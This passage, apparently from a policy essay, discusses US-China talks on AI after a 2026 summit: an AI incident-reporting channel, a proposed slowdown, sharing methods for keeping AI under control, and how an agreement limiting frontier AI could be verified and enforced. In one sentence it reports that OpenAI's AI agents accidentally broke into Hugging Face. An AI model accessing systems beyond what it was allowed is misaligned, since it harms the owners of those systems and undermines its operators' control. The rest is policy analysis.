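After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. They planned a further exchange by November. In its statement, Beijing called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The difference in names may be minor, or it could mean the two governments don't yet agree on which danger they are meeting to discuss. The day after the announcement, Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported.

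The incident channel could be valuable even without a slowdown. If AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry by accident, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Washington could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But Washington would have to know about the break-in first, so the channel would work much better if companies had to detect such incidents and report them quickly to their governments.

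Beijing has described the slowdown proposal as a Cold War tactic. It has reason to be suspicious, because a freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, particularly if Washington kept its chip controls. The description could also be a bargaining position, or an excuse to continue development. American officials can't tell which from the words alone. They could learn more by offering terms that remove the suspected advantage, such as limits on both countries' most capable systems combined with some relaxation of chip controls for uses that inspectors can check. If Beijing refused that as well, suspicion of an American trick would be a less convincing explanation.

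Some cooperation requires less trust. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and his co-authors suggest sharing methods for keeping AI under control for the same reason. Sharing these methods is a sensible place to start, but a method that makes AI obey its owner also helps an owner who wants to dominate others.

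### What verification would require

An agreement to limit frontier AI would need a way to establish where large collections of chips are, what they are being used for, and how capable the resulting models are before release. Hendrycks and Khoja favour using chips that can confirm their location and having AI help inspect data centres. An AI inspector might report that a data centre is within the limits without revealing its owner's secrets, but both governments would have to trust the inspector, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it.

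Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are used for, because the same data centre can switch from running models for customers to training a forbidden one. They would therefore need records of what the chips did and a way to detect false records. They would also have to look for undeclared sites.

The longer a secret project takes, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If they have a 20% chance each month of discovering a hidden project, they have a 49% chance of finding it within three months and a 93% chance within a year. More efficient AI methods make inspection harder. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. An agreement would therefore have to lower its limits regularly, and would eventually cover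 computers that universities and ordinary companies use.

An agreement would also need a way to respond to violations. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions but acknowledge that few concrete proposals exist. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would make an agreement enforceable and give states a reason to accept inspections. Sanctions may not deter a state that expects its secret project to make them ineffective within months. Sabotage would work faster, but only if each country left its most important data centres open to attack by the other.
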